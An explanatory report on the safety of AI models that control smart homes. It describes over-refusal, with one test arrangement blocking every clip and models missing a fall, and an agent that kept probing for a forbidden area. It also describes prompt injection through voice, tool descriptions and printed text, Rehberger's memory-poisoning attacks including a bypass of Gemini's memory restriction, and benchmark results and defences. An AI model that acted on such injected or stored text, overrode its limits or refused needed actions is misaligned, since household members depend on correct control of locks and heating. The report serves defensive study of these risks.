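Zhang and colleagues measure the two kinds of error separately. The unsafe-execution rate is the share of clips calling for no action in which the system acted, and the safe-completion rate is the share of clips calling for action in which it did what was needed. With so few clips, counts are clearer than percentages.

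| System | Unsafe actions (of 14) | Needed actions completed (of 3) | Asked the user (of 17) | Correct decisions (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Vision model, basic setting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Vision model with a scene description | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Audio-visual model, basic setting | 1 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
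| Audio-visual model with transcripts | 0 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Three specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| One model judging between two others | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 |

The specialist arrangement achieved the highest accuracy of any system using a model by blocking all 17 clips. Transcripts made the vision model perform worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to transcription errors. More video did not help either. With 64 or more frames, the model acted on an injected command that it had blocked when given fewer, sharper frames.

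All nine arrangements that used a multimodal model, including two that the table leaves out, missed the fall, but in different ways. The vision model usually blocked the alert, while the audio-visual model asked the user, which might help someone who is able to answer. Asking is weak evidence of caution, though, because the audio-visual model changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips over five repeated runs with a scene description.

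The detectors' row shows what Zhang and colleagues expected a wake-word spotter, a pose detector or a program that looks for words on a screen to do, as they did not run any detectors. They had put a cue for one of these in every clip, so the 14 unsafe actions follow from the test's design and do not measure how often such products go wrong.

This also weakens the paper's main proposal, which is to send each decision to whichever system suits it better. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a perfect choice between the detectors and the vision model would be right in 16 of 17 clips. But the detectors always acted and the vision model almost never did, so choosing correctly between them amounts to deciding correctly whether to act. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the two systems complement each other. Using a physical sensor to detect falls and a model to filter out false alarms is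 still sensible, but it needs testing with real sensors.

Seventeen clips are enough to show that a failure is possible but too few to establish how common it is. A system that acted wrongly on one no-action event in ten would still get through 14 of them without a mistake about 23% of the time (0.9<sup>14</sup>). A system that carried out 60% of genuine requests would fail three in a row about 6% of the time (0.4<sup>3</sup>). These calculations also treat the clips as independent samples of home life, although the same small team wrote, acted and labelled them. The consistent refusals across several arrangements are decent evidence of a bias in these models when they have no special training for the task, but they don't show how a commercial assistant would behave.

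An error rate that looks excellent in a test of this size could be intolerable in a real home, depending on how much stray speech the system hears. If an always-listening system heard 200 stray remarks a day and wrongly acted on 1% of them, the household would get two unwanted actions a day.

### Does it matter if the attacker has to be within earshot?

Sugawara and colleagues describe the working assumption behind voice products as being that people nearby are legitimate users, and that walls, locked doors and closed windows keep everyone else out. This is reasonable for many devices, since someone close enough to speak to the assistant could press the light switch anyway. The assumption is strongest against ultrasonic attacks, which in their early form worked at distances between 2 and 175 centimetres, because an intruder who can bring equipment within two metres of the speaker has easier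 ways to cause trouble.

Sound can enter a home without the person who made it. A caller on speakerphone may be in another country. A television or radio programme plays in many homes at once, and Esposito and colleagues' radio station could have sent commands to several Echos at the same time. Voices from the street come in through open windows, and the laser attack worked through closed windows.

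Being within earshot of the assistant does not necessarily mean a person has permission to control the home's devices. A guest can talk to the assistant without having the owner's phone or the alarm code, and so can a child who is too short to reach the lock.

Attackers who use ordinary speech risk being noticed, since a stranger shouting through the window at night is likely to wake the people inside. This probably makes deliberate voice attacks rare, but it doesn't prevent accidents, such as a device mistaking speech in a cookery programme for a command.

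The objection therefore holds for a lamp, which anyone in the room could switch on by hand. It fails for a front-door lock, because someone outside without a key may still be able to make the assistant hear them.

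## Tool calls that exceed or mistake what the user wanted

An assistant can unlock the front door by mistake even when it hears the right person correctly and reads nothing hostile. The cause may be an error by the model, a tool with more authority than the task needs, or a tool that someone built to do harm. The examples in the table are illustrations, not reported incidents.

| Cause | Household example | What could have prevented it |
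|---|---|---|
| The model makes a mistake | Someone asks for everything in the hall to go off at bedtime, and the model's call covers the front-door lock as well as the lamps | Keeping the lock out of the model's reach, or giving locks their own command |
| The tool allows too much | An owner connects a chat app to dim the lamps, and the connection also lets it change the boiler's settings | A connection limited to the lamps |
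| The tool is hostile | An owner adds a free recipe service, whose operator has designed its tool to collect details of when the house is empty | Not using the service in a conversation that has access to the home |

However a bad call starts, including through injected text, the tools available to the model limit the damage it can do.

### When "off" means unlocked

Home Assistant sends the model standing instructions along with the user's request. Under the instructions in its 2026 code, the model should lock a door with `HassTurnOn` and unlock it with `HassTurnOff`. The same `HassTurnOn` command also opens garage doors.

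This naming makes the bedtime mistake easier to make. If the lock is exposed and the model's call names the hall but not the kind of device, the call could include the lock. The model's standing instructions are to prefer giving both the area and the kind of device, which would confine the call to lights. But this is only guidance, and the wording doesn't make it a rule that ordinary software enforces.

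General commands keep the list of tools short, which probably helps small models choose correctly. A separate unlocking command would lengthen the list slightly, but would make it easier for software to recognise an unlocking request and ask for confirmation.

Developers have also drafted a change to the same code that would let the model specify a device by its exact identifier instead of its everyday name. This would help the model pick the right lamp when two have similar names, but not when it has misunderstood which one the user meant.

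Limiting which devices are exposed to a language model is a firmer safeguard than giving it instructions, because ordinary code enforces the limit. According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, the built-in Assist interface gives a language model the same exposed devices and abilities as the fixed-command program, and no administrative tasks. Neither that documentation nor Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* lists the kinds of device that are exposed by default, so an owner has to check the exposed entities page to find out (an "entity" is an individual control or sensor). Since November 2026 owners have been able to expose many entities at once by selecting them in a table, which saves time but makes it easier to include a lock by accident.

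### A wider set of built-in tools

The exposed list no longer limits every built-in connection. Home Assistant can act as an MCP server, which lets an outside AI app such as ChatGPT or Claude control the home. It divides the tools into two built-in sets. "Device control" can read and operate only exposed devices. The other set, also called "Home Assistant", can read every device's state, the logs and the history, and can perform any action, including operating a lock that the owner left unexposed.

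New installations offer both sets by default, along with any sets that other add-ons supply later. They also require an administrator account, which stops a lodger with an ordinary account from connecting an app with full access. But the owner is the person most likely to connect one, and usually has an administrator account already. Installations from before these options existed keep their earlier selection, which may be narrower.

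Home Assistant's developers added these powers over a few months. *2026.10* (Nijhof, 2026) introduced a way to connect an AI app in one click. The next month's release notes, *2026.11* (Nijhof, 2026), covered new troubleshooting tools. According to Releasebot's copy in *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), an assistant could now search for available actions and call one, and owners should "give it the access you are comfortable with and no more". In December, the assistant also became able to add integrations, the software that connects Home Assistant to devices and services.

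In *J'ai laissé une IA prendre le contrôle de ma maison connectée*, the journalist Grumiaux (2026) connected Claude to Home Assistant and found that it could control lamps and even operate a lock. Grumiaux found the system less appealing because of its limits and the permissions the owner had to manage. This was one person's trial, published a few days before the November release, and it does not show how often such a system makes mistakes.

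An owner can switch the main connection to read-only, which removes the tools that change anything. This setting is off by default and applies only to the main web address of the MCP server. Each set of tools also has its own address, which ignores the setting. The setting also relies on developers to label whether a tool only reads, whether it can alter or remove something, and whether it reaches outside Home Assistant. If a developer leaves the labels out, Home Assistant assumes the least safe case, but a tool wrongly labeled as read-only stays available.

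Whether a tool call needs the user's confirmation depends on the app making the call. Claude asks for permission before it uses a tool, unless the user has chosen always to allow it. Always allowing a tool that only reads the temperature is fairly safe, but the wider set of tools includes a general one that can call any action. A user who chooses "always allow" after tiring of approving that tool for the lamps would presumably also be approving it for the lock.

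Logs can help owners trace a mistake. The November release added an action history that lists each action's target, time and cause. In December, Home Assistant began showing when each long-lived access token was last used. An owner who finds a window open and thinks to check the logs can now see whether a model, a timer or a person opened it.

### Community servers and long-lived tokens

Before Home Assistant widened its own tools, volunteers had built MCP servers that could do more. One of the more extensive is ha-mcp, whose tools can create and edit automations, redesign dashboards and analyse camera pictures. Its *FAQ & Troubleshooting* compares its more than 80 tools with about 15 in the built-in server, and describes the difference as administering the system instead of operating devices. In a comparison listed on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the built-in server reaches only exposed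 devices. That is no longer true of new installations, but ha-mcp's ability to write automations still matters.

An automation is a saved rule, such as "close the blinds at sunset", that runs without the model. If a model misunderstands a request for an automation, a window may open every night until someone finds the rule, whereas a misunderstood one-time command would open it only once. The model might also write a rule that works for a weekday in June but overlook that the family is away in August.

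Many community servers connect with a long-lived access token, which lets a program use Home Assistant as a particular account without signing in each time. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes agent, says that once the agent's Home Assistant plugin is installed, adding a token automatically turns on the tools for controlling devices. Home Assistant then appears in the agent alongside messaging services such as Telegram and Discord, so the same program receives messages and controls the home.

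Security also depends on how the server protects its own connection. Glama's *hass mcp* describes a server that holds the owner's token and can also be set to accept requests over a network. Its developers warn that in this mode, anyone who can reach the server's port (its numbered connection point on the computer) can call any tool, including one that unlocks doors. Someone on the same network might then be able to call these tools without the token or a language model.

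One way of connecting to ha-mcp uses a secret web address as the credential unless the owner turns on account sign-in, according to PyPI's *ha mcp dev*. Anyone who obtains the address can then use the connection. Version 7.0.0 removed a field from the sign-in form to fix two flaws, one that could let an attacker choose where the server sends requests and another that could run an attacker's code in a user's browser. Version 9.0.0, released in October 2026, added an administrator account step, as Glama notes. These fixes suggest that the project is well maintained, but they also show that each extra server gives attackers more software to break into.

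Some developers try to limit access within the server. *Home Assistant Admin MCP*, by lemanjo, describes a server that checks each request against the owner's chosen policy, and it advises owners to start in read-only mode. Administrator mode can change devices, automations and configuration files, and can restart Home Assistant. One setting therefore determines whether the server only lets a model inspect the home or gives it broad control.

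### When the tool itself is hostile

An owner can also give the home's own model access to outside tools. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client* suggests adding a project tracker, a web search service or a memory that lasts between conversations. Home Assistant fetches the list of tools from the outside server and offers them to the model the same way it offers its own.

The model chooses between those tools using descriptions written by the server's operator. A dishonest operator can use these descriptions to encourage the model to send information the task doesn't need, such as whether anyone is at home, or to try to influence how the model uses other tools in the conversation. The recipe service in the opening example has no access to the lock, but its descriptions could affect a model that does.

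In Home Assistant, the owner must allow an outside server's tools as a whole set before the model can use them, and can keep Device control selected at the same time. Home Assistant checks the server for changes to its tool list every 30 minutes, so a server that was harmless when the owner approved it could later add a tool or rewrite a description. The documentation doesn't mention any step where the owner approves such a change.

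Hostile software that the owner installs inside Home Assistant is more dangerous still. Since November 2026, the Marketplace has offered community-built integrations from the settings menu, with a notice that the project does not test or audit them and that they run inside Home Assistant. An outside MCP server has to get the model to make a harmful call, but a malicious integration may not need the model at all, so better models would not protect the home from it.

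### How often models carry out household requests correctly

If a user asks for a bedroom heater that does not exist, the model should refuse or ask what the user meant. If it turns on the nearest real heater instead, it may warm an empty room, or heat clothes that someone has left drying on the heater, which could start a fire.

HomeBench (2025) is a set of about 175,000 test requests, each involving one or more devices. It includes valid instructions and invalid ones, such as those for missing devices. In the mixed category, a single request combines parts the system should carry out with parts it cannot. According to Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, this category was the hardest for every model tested, and the best model had a success score of 38%.

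In their own study, published in October 2026, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez took the 4,414 mixed requests, set aside 441 for tuning and tested six models on 250 others. They gave each model the list of devices and tools, then compared its commands with a correct answer. They scored the results with F1, which combines two measures:

- Precision is the share of the commands the model issued that were correct.
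- Recall is the share of the required commands that the model issued.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a user asks for four things, and the model does three of them but fails to turn off a fan. All three commands are correct, so precision is 100%. Recall is 75%, and F1 is about 86%. A model that missed one of four actions every time would average about 86% without ever completing a request. Comparing the study's F1 scores with HomeBench's 38% therefore doesn't show that models have become more than twice as reliable.

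F1 also doesn't measure how serious an error is. If the model in this example left the right fan on and also turned off the wrong one, precision, recall and F1 would all be 75%. They would be the same if the extra command unlocked the front door instead.

| Model | Year | 250 mixed requests, before tuning | 250 mixed requests, after tuning | 25 failure-recovery cases, before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
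| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 87% | 89% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 | 2025 | 86% | 90% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 86% | 86% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 79% | 85% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 46% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 34% | 38% | 41% |

Tuning here meant automatically improving the models' instructions using worked examples. It raised five of the six scores, but the reported margin of error is up to 6.2 percentage points, so the smaller gains could be chance. The gap between the best four models and the other two is much too large to be chance.

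The researchers also let the models act, look at the result and try again. Five of the six did slightly worse than with a single attempt. In another version, the model also wrote notes on its failures and kept up to three, and the same five again did worse. Most of these differences are small, but they provide no evidence that more steps help a model reliably notice and correct its own mistakes.

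All six models are old. Home Assistant added support for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in November 2026, and an owner who uses a current commercial model would probably see fewer errors. The results for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 are more relevant to someone who still runs an older model at home, although newer models that can run at home are probably better too.

### Recovering from failures and noticing that something is wrong

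The failure-recovery cases tested what a model would do when something in the home had broken. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used Claude Opus 4.7 to write 50 cases and checked them by hand. The cases covered ten kinds of problems, including power cuts, sensors that disagree, failed updates and threats to life. In the 25 reported results, no model averaged above 49% with any of the methods.

These scores are less informative than the ones for ordinary requests. Most of the 95% confidence intervals extend eight to ten points either side, and the models all scored about the same before tuning, although some had been far better than others at the household requests. This may be because there are several sensible ways to respond to a power cut, and comparing each response with a single correct answer gives too little credit for the others.

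Across the six models, the mean score on these cases was 43.4% for one attempt, 43.5% for repeated steps and 42.3% for repeated steps with notes. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez nevertheless conclude that models working in repeated steps did better, and recommend using them for recovery from failures. Some models did improve, but 25 cases are weak evidence for any method.

*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell that a home was in a dangerous or faulty state, using 4,400 samples covering 15 kinds of anomaly. Some samples were snapshots of 62 devices, with anomalies such as the heating and the air conditioning both being on. Others were sequences of 20 to 4,732 changes, in which a tap might run for too long or a humidifier run while the air kept getting drier.

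Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model since surpassed by newer ones, detected anomalies with 66.1% accuracy in the snapshots and 57.8% in the sequences. Models that detected a problem often gave the wrong cause, which can lead to the wrong repair. For example, a model that attributes a pipe leak to a faulty sensor may turn off the sensor.

The researchers built the anomalies by editing normal records, some from real homes and some written by GPT-5. They checked 200 of the synthetic sequences by hand, and 197 met their standards. The test data is therefore fairly clean, but real faults may be more obvious or more confusing. The test also measures only whether a model recognises a problem, not whether it would cause one. It matters for tool calls because an owner cannot rely on such a model to notice that its own earlier call left a door unlocked.

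### Why researchers chose the wider interface

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez avoided Home Assistant's built-in interface because they wanted an agent that could help an owner find out why an automation had failed or a device had gone offline, which requires error logs and administrative controls. An agent that can only switch on and off the lamps exposed to it can do little about a broken connection to a lamp's manufacturer.

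The researchers' own tools simulated a privileged user's access. The researchers used a revocable token, left out critical devices, and kept the agent away from the part of Home Assistant that manages the operating system and network settings. The test home had both dummy devices and real ones, such as a smart light.

The researchers tested one of these limits by asking the agent for information from the forbidden area. The agent could not get in, but it kept trying to find the information with the tools it had. It failed because no available tool led to the area, not because it restrained itself. This is decent evidence for building limits into the tools. The test used direct requests from the researchers, so it does not show how the system would fare against a skilled attacker.

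Repairing a home system requires the widest authority, but the failure-recovery tests, though flawed, give little reason to trust the tested models with it. A model that could only read logs and suggest repairs would still provide much of the benefit.

Home Assistant's newer tools offer owners much of the access that the researchers had to build for themselves. Owners can fairly easily copy the researchers' revocable token and block on the operating system. Leaving out critical devices is harder, because a real home may already have a connected lock or boiler, and the wider set of tools reaches both even if the owner has not exposed them.

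## False entries in an assistant's memory

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in what an assistant stores and uses in later sessions. A hostile message normally stops having an effect when its conversation ends, but if the assistant saves something from the message, the effect can return weeks later.

Suppose an owner asks an assistant to summarise a newsletter, and the assistant saves a false note from it that the owner likes the bedrooms at 24 degrees at night. A month later the owner says "Set the heating for the night", and the model chooses 24. The request is genuine and the newsletter is no longer in the conversation, but the model uses the saved preference because the owner didn't give a temperature. Memory would hardly affect a complete request, such as one to turn on the hall light.

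### How text becomes a memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four routes by which an agent writes to its long-term memory:

- **Command:** some text instructs the agent to remember something, and it does.
- **Standing rule:** the builder's instructions tell the model to save anything useful, and the model judges each item it reads.
- **Summary:** when a conversation ends or grows too long, the model condenses it and saves the result.
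- **Skill:** after finishing a task, the model writes down the steps as a procedure to reuse.

Only the first route needs a command. On the other three, a false statement can enter memory because the model judges it worth keeping.

Some memory systems keep short extracted facts, some keep notes on whole conversations, and some link facts in a graph. They also differ in how stored entries reach the model. Hermes, the agent from Nous Research, copies its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw, another personal agent, fetches entries only when the model calls a search tool. Many other systems compare the user's request with the stored entries and add the closest matches to the context.

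Dash and colleagues count nine weaknesses along these routes. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or track where a passage came from. Two are in the builder's written instructions, which give vague rules about what to save and let summaries treat outside text like the user's own words. The other five are in the surrounding software. It mixes all sources in one context, saves entries without checking them, lets outside text influence when a summary happens, saves new skills unchecked, and refines a skill each time it runs, which can entrench a hostile step.

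### Why a stored entry is harder to deal with

A memory entry often lacks the sender and date that an injected message has, and a false one such as "prefers 24 degrees at night" reads like something the owner once said. Deleting the newsletter that planted the entry does not remove it. Gemini's memory is also tied to the account, so a false entry planted through a phone carries over to every other device where the user uses Gemini (The Hacker News, 2026).

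Correcting the assistant in conversation may not help for long. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted memory entries that favoured a risky tool over a safe one, then corrected the agent in conversation after it misbehaved. In every trial, the agent used the risky tool again when a later task retrieved the entry. An owner therefore has to find and delete the entry.

### Rehberger's disclosures

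Johann Rehberger told OpenAI in May 2024 that a website or document could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one. The next month Rehberger sent a demonstration in which an instruction saved to memory made the Mac version of ChatGPT send the user's messages to an outside server in every later conversation. OpenAI released a fix in September 2024. According to *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, the fix closed the channel that carried the data out, but untrusted text could still write memories.

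Techzine reports that Google and other chatbot developers then restricted changes to long-term memory. Gemini generally would not use its memory tool while processing untrusted text. Rehberger bypassed this with delayed tool invocation, using a document the user asked Gemini to summarise. Gemini treated the user's ordinary reply as a request to save the document's false claims. Rehberger reported this to Google in December 2024 and published it in February 2025 on Embrace The Red, in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

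Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. In a statement to Ars Technica that Fudzilla quotes, it said an attacker would have to trick the user into summarising a malicious document, and that memory has "a limited impact on a user session". Gemini also notified users when it saved something to memory. The rating is defensible for a chatbot that might get someone's age wrong because of a false entry, but less so when the same account controls the heating.

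In August 2025, SafeBreach reported to Google that its researchers had used message notifications to save a false name and a daily task in Gemini, among other attacks. Google gave the report high priority and confirmed in November 2025 that improved classifiers had mitigated the problem. The general weakness remained after these repairs. *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026) describes how outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store false memories, and finds that defences written into a model's instructions work inconsistently.

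### How often the attacks work

Three studies from 2026 measured memory poisoning in test environments, none of which contained a home device.

Dash and colleagues published MPBench in June, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases involving files, web pages, email, calendars, Slack messages, scripts and skills. They ran two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model, gpt-oss-120b. After each task they checked whether the agent had stored the false entry. They then opened a new session, made a related request and checked whether the entry affected the response.

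| What the agent wrongly accepts | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used, if stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| A command tied to the user's later reply | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| A claim that seems important because it recurs | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A false fact presented as ordinary information | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
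| A false record of a past task | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A reusable procedure with a hostile step | no such route | no such route | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

The "used" columns count only entries that the agent had already stored. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against reading such a rate as the success rate of the whole attack. Multiplying the two rates for each row and averaging the results gives a whole-attack success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

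Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in design. Hermes saves more freely and loads what it has saved into every session, which also makes it more useful on long projects. The result matters for homes because Hermes can control devices through Home Assistant. But both agents ran on the same 2025 model, and a current model might resist more of these attacks.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) tested five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) with four models. Each agent first built a memory from 32 emails and calendar events in a simulated office week. The researchers then sent it one of 16 hostile emails or invitations and later made an ordinary request related to the attack. The agents stored the hostile content in about 98% of trials and acted on it in about 60%. The paper describes the 60% figure as a rate after retrieval,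 so the share of all attacks that succeeded may be somewhat lower.

ExpeL followed false entries least often, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. It stores past attempts at tasks, which the model treats as examples instead of established facts. But ordinary prompt injection worked on ExpeL 92% of the time and almost never on most of the others.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed the effects for longer. Their benchmark has 155 runs of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. They inserted hostile text once, usually in the first task, and counted how many later tasks it affected. In a second round, another model first refined the text to suit each memory system. In a third round, the memory already held about 48 unrelated conversations. The figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna.

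| Memory system | Hostile text stored (first round) | Later tasks affected: original text | Later tasks affected: refined text | Later tasks affected: memory already full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 99% | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 98% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

The attacks rarely failed at the storage step. In the first round, the model acted on the hostile text in at most about a quarter of the tasks where the system retrieved it. Graphiti often stored the text but did not return it, because it answers searches with extracted facts instead of the original passages.

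The figures in the last column are lower partly because it mixes tasks from all four fields and partly because the older conversations crowded out the hostile entry. Letta retrieved the entry for 56% of later mixed tasks without the older conversations and 8% with them. Even a low rate per task can give an attacker a good chance of succeeding over a whole run. With a full memory, Memora's agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of runs.

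Torres and colleagues' 60% and Yang and colleagues' single-digit percentages are compatible because they measure different things. Torres and colleagues chose a later request that matched the attack, as when someone eventually asks about the heating. Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many unrelated to the hostile text.

### From a false entry to the heating

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a poisoned memory causing an assistant to operate a home device. Nassi and colleagues operated devices using only text in the current conversation. SafeBreach lists device control and memory poisoning as separate results of its notification attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, describes repeated unsafe physical behaviour from poisoned personal memory as a possible risk, not a reported event.

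The link between false memories and device control is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one. Researchers have planted false entries in Gemini's memory and have separately operated devices through it. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that stored entries can change what an agent does. In their tests with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stored entry changed which tool the agent chose in at least 97% of trials, and in at least 92% when it was stored among 100 harmless entries. Agents with only harmless memories never made the change. A thermostat command is also a tool call, so a false preference could plausibly alter it.

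Those rates would probably be lower in a home. Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could talk to the agent directly, and the false entries they tested were forceful rules about tools. The agents' default instructions also gave priority to stored preferences, although removing that instruction made little difference. A mild remark about bedroom temperature has less force than a rule, but it is also less likely to look wrong to anyone who reads it.

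### Schedules and automations

An assistant can also save a false instruction outside its memory, either as a scheduled action, which repeats a request at set times, or as a Home Assistant automation. If the false preference led the assistant to write an automation for the bedroom heating, the automation would keep running after the memory entry was deleted. Better models and injection detectors would not stop it either, because the automation runs without a model.

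A scheduled action uses the model every time it runs, so a later improvement to the model or its filters might stop the action. But if the scheduled task is to read new messages, each run also brings new untrusted content into the context without any request from the user.

The assistant stores a skill as a set of steps and loads it for any task that seems to match, so a hostile step learned while adjusting one room could reappear when the owner asks about another. An owner who finds one false memory entry should therefore also check the assistant's scheduled actions, its skills and the home's automations.

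### Defences and what they cost

Filters for ordinary prompt injection catch only some of these attacks because they look for instructions, which a false statement of fact doesn't contain. Dash and colleagues tested four filters on attacks and on harmless text. Torres and colleagues built a defence, AM-Sentry, which checks entries before storing them and again after retrieving them. Yang and colleagues left defences to later work.

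| Defence | Effect on attacks | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | Caught 68% | Flagged 1% of harmless text |
| CommandSans | Caught 52% | Flagged 45% |
| PIGuard | Caught 38% | Flagged 0.3% |
| DataFilter | Caught 23% | Flagged 53% |
| AM-Sentry, strictest setting | Cut success to under 12% with three models and 20% with Llama 3.1 8B | Answer scores mostly fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1, and by more with Llama and ExpeL |

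Retraining or adapting three of the filters to catch memory attacks helped only a little, and PromptArmor caught fewer attacks afterwards. The wording of an attack also makes a large difference. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor with GPT-5.4 mini, it caught 85% of attacks phrased as orders and 6% of those phrased as polite information.

AM-Sentry's results are much better, but the attackers in the test did not know about it, and the same team wrote the attacks, the defence and the test of usefulness. AM-Sentry also needs a capable model. Without the check after retrieval, its strictest setting still let Llama store 77% of the hostile entries.

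The middle setting shows how such a defence could miss a small household preference. A language model scores each proposed entry from 0 to 1 on four points, and ordinary code combines the scores:

- Usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability
- Vulnerability = type of entry × (1 − origin)

The code stores an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The false night temperature scores 0.5 for type because it is a preference, and 0.2 for origin because it came from an untrusted email. Its vulnerability is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, which is under the limit. Any preference would pass this test, whoever sent it, because a preference's vulnerability cannot exceed 0.5. If the model rates the entry as moderately useful and of medium reliability, its usefulness is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the code stores it. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that they chose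 the weights by intuition. Their strictest setting suits this case better because it checks directly whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour.

**Refusing to store anything after reading untrusted content** is a simpler rule that ordinary code can enforce. Gemini's early restriction came close to it, but failed because it no longer applied on the user's next turn. The refusal has to hold for as long as the untrusted text, or anything the model wrote from it, remains in the context. Rehberger recommends requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive action after the model reads untrusted content. The drawback is that an assistant could not save the boiler engineer's new number from an email unless the user approved the entry. None of the three studies measured how much a strict version of this rule would annoy people.

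**Recording where each entry came from** would preserve more of memory's usefulness. Dash and colleagues suggest this so that software can give less weight to entries from outside sources or set them aside. An entry's origin can become unclear when a model condenses a user's remarks and a stranger's email into one summary. Xu and colleagues found that summarising before storage cut the share of hostile entries that survived from almost all to just under two thirds, but all of those that survived still worked.

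Labels also help little if only the model reads them. Xu and colleagues stored the builder's rules separately from the user's preferences and told the model that the rules always took priority. Across three models and two software frameworks, the hostile entry still succeeded in 3% to 100% of trials. In a home, ordinary code could do more with the same labels. For example, it could require confirmation for any heating command influenced by an entry from outside text, if it can trace that influence.

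Letting users review entries works best at the moment of saving, when they still remember what they asked for. Gemini's notice linked to the saved entries, and Rehberger advises users of both Gemini and ChatGPT to check their lists regularly. Users can easily spot a false name in the list, but they may miss a temperature saved as 24 degrees instead of 19, especially if someone else in the household could have said it. Reviewing also becomes impractical when a system saves a note after every session.

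Expiry dates on memory entries would limit how long an undetected false entry can do harm, but owners would have to repeat lasting preferences. None of the three studies tested this. Yang and colleagues found that the effect of hostile text faded over long runs in four of the five systems, but in Letta it stayed at about 15% of tasks even after more than 30 further sessions. They also found that hostile text spreads when an agent acts on a false entry and then saves a record of what it did, which puts a second copy in memory. In the first round, such copies were present in 18% to 40% of the tasks for which the systems retrieved hostile text. An expiry date on the original entry would not remove these copies unless the software gave them the same date.

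## Hobby robots that take orders from a language model

A typical hobby robot of this kind has two motorized wheels, a small computer, a camera, a microphone and a range sensor, which measures the distance to nearby objects. A separate program handles each part, and ROS 2 passes messages between the programs through named channels called topics. For example, the range sensor's program publishes distances on one topic, and the motor program receives speed commands on another.

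The language model may run on the robot, on another computer in the house or on a company's servers. It chooses one of a few actions, such as going forward, turning left or stopping. Ordinary code converts that choice into a forward speed, v, and a turning rate, ω. If the wheels are a distance L apart, the wheel speeds are:

- left wheel = v − ωL/2
- right wheel = v + ωL/2

If a robot's wheels are 20 centimetres apart and it moves forward at 0.2 metres a second while turning left at 1 radian a second, its left wheel runs at 0.1 metres a second and its right wheel at 0.3. This calculation doesn't include the robot's surroundings. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* that a command to move forward may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

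Strangers can influence every input in this build, though some take more effort than others.

| Input | How a stranger could influence it |
|---|---|
| Camera | Put printed text where the robot will see it, such as on a parcel |
| Microphone | Speak nearby, over a speakerphone or on television, as with a home speaker |
| Range sensor | Place an object in front of it, or send false readings over an unsecured network |
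| Other ROS 2 messages | Join the robot's network, or get a hostile program onto the robot |
| Web pages and messages | Write them, if the owner lets the model read them |

### One simulated robot and five models

Dorzhiev (June 2026), in *RIPA*, tested attacks that used printed text, sound and false range readings on a TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. In the main test, the language model received text of the kind the robot would read from an object and chose which of two zones the robot should drive to. An attack succeeded if the robot went to the attacker's zone.

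Dorzhiev wrote three hostile texts. One openly ordered the model to change its task, and the other two imitated the formatting of text from the system. Each model received each text 100 times. The table lists the models by their approximate number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Model | Parameters | Open order | First imitation | Second imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
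| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Larger models did not consistently do better. The smallest model did as badly as the 70-billion-parameter one, and two small models resisted an open order that the two largest nearly always followed. Dorzhiev cautions that the models also differ in their makers and training, so the results show only that size alone does not protect a robot. The two small models that resisted the open order followed both imitations every time, perhaps because their training taught them to recognise the usual wording of an attack.

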